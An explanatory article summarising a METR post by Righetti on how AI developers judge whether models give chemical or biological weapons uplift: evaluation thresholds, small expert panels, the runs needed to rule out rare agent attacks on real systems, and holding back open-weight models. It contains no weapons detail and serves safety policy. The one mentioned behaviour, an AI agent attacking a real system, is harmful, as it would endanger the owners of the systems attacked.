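Anthropic has separate thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons and for help with new ones. In June 2026 it reported that its model Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for new weapons. Whether such a finding is convincing depends on the burden of proof. The evaluations behind the similar judgement on Mythos 5.1 involved possibly fewer than ten experts. They may be enough to say that nobody has shown that model to be dangerous, but they are weak evidence that it is not.

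Developers cannot always prove safety when the harm is rare. To be 95% sure that an AI agent attacks a real system in fewer than one in 100,000 runs, a developer would need about 300,000 runs without an attack. The runs would also have to resemble ordinary use.

According to Righetti's post for METR, companies could once help to rule out biological risks by showing that their models did worse than experts on written tests. But by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, so written tests can no longer show that a model is safe. High scores do not prove that a model is dangerous either, since the Active Site trial found no significant gain in the laboratory.

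Righetti would spend less effort on proving that current systems are safe and more on working out how to recognise a dangerous one. He also thinks companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because the work can take months. Preparing a safeguard is less of a burden than imposing it on every user, so it makes sense to start preparing one at a lower probability of harm.

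He would accept somewhat higher risk for a few months between trials if misuse is unlikely and the company can still tighten its safeguards. That reasoning does not apply to a model that anyone can download. The company cannot recall the copies, so missing a harm does more damage, and the threshold for holding the model back should be lower.
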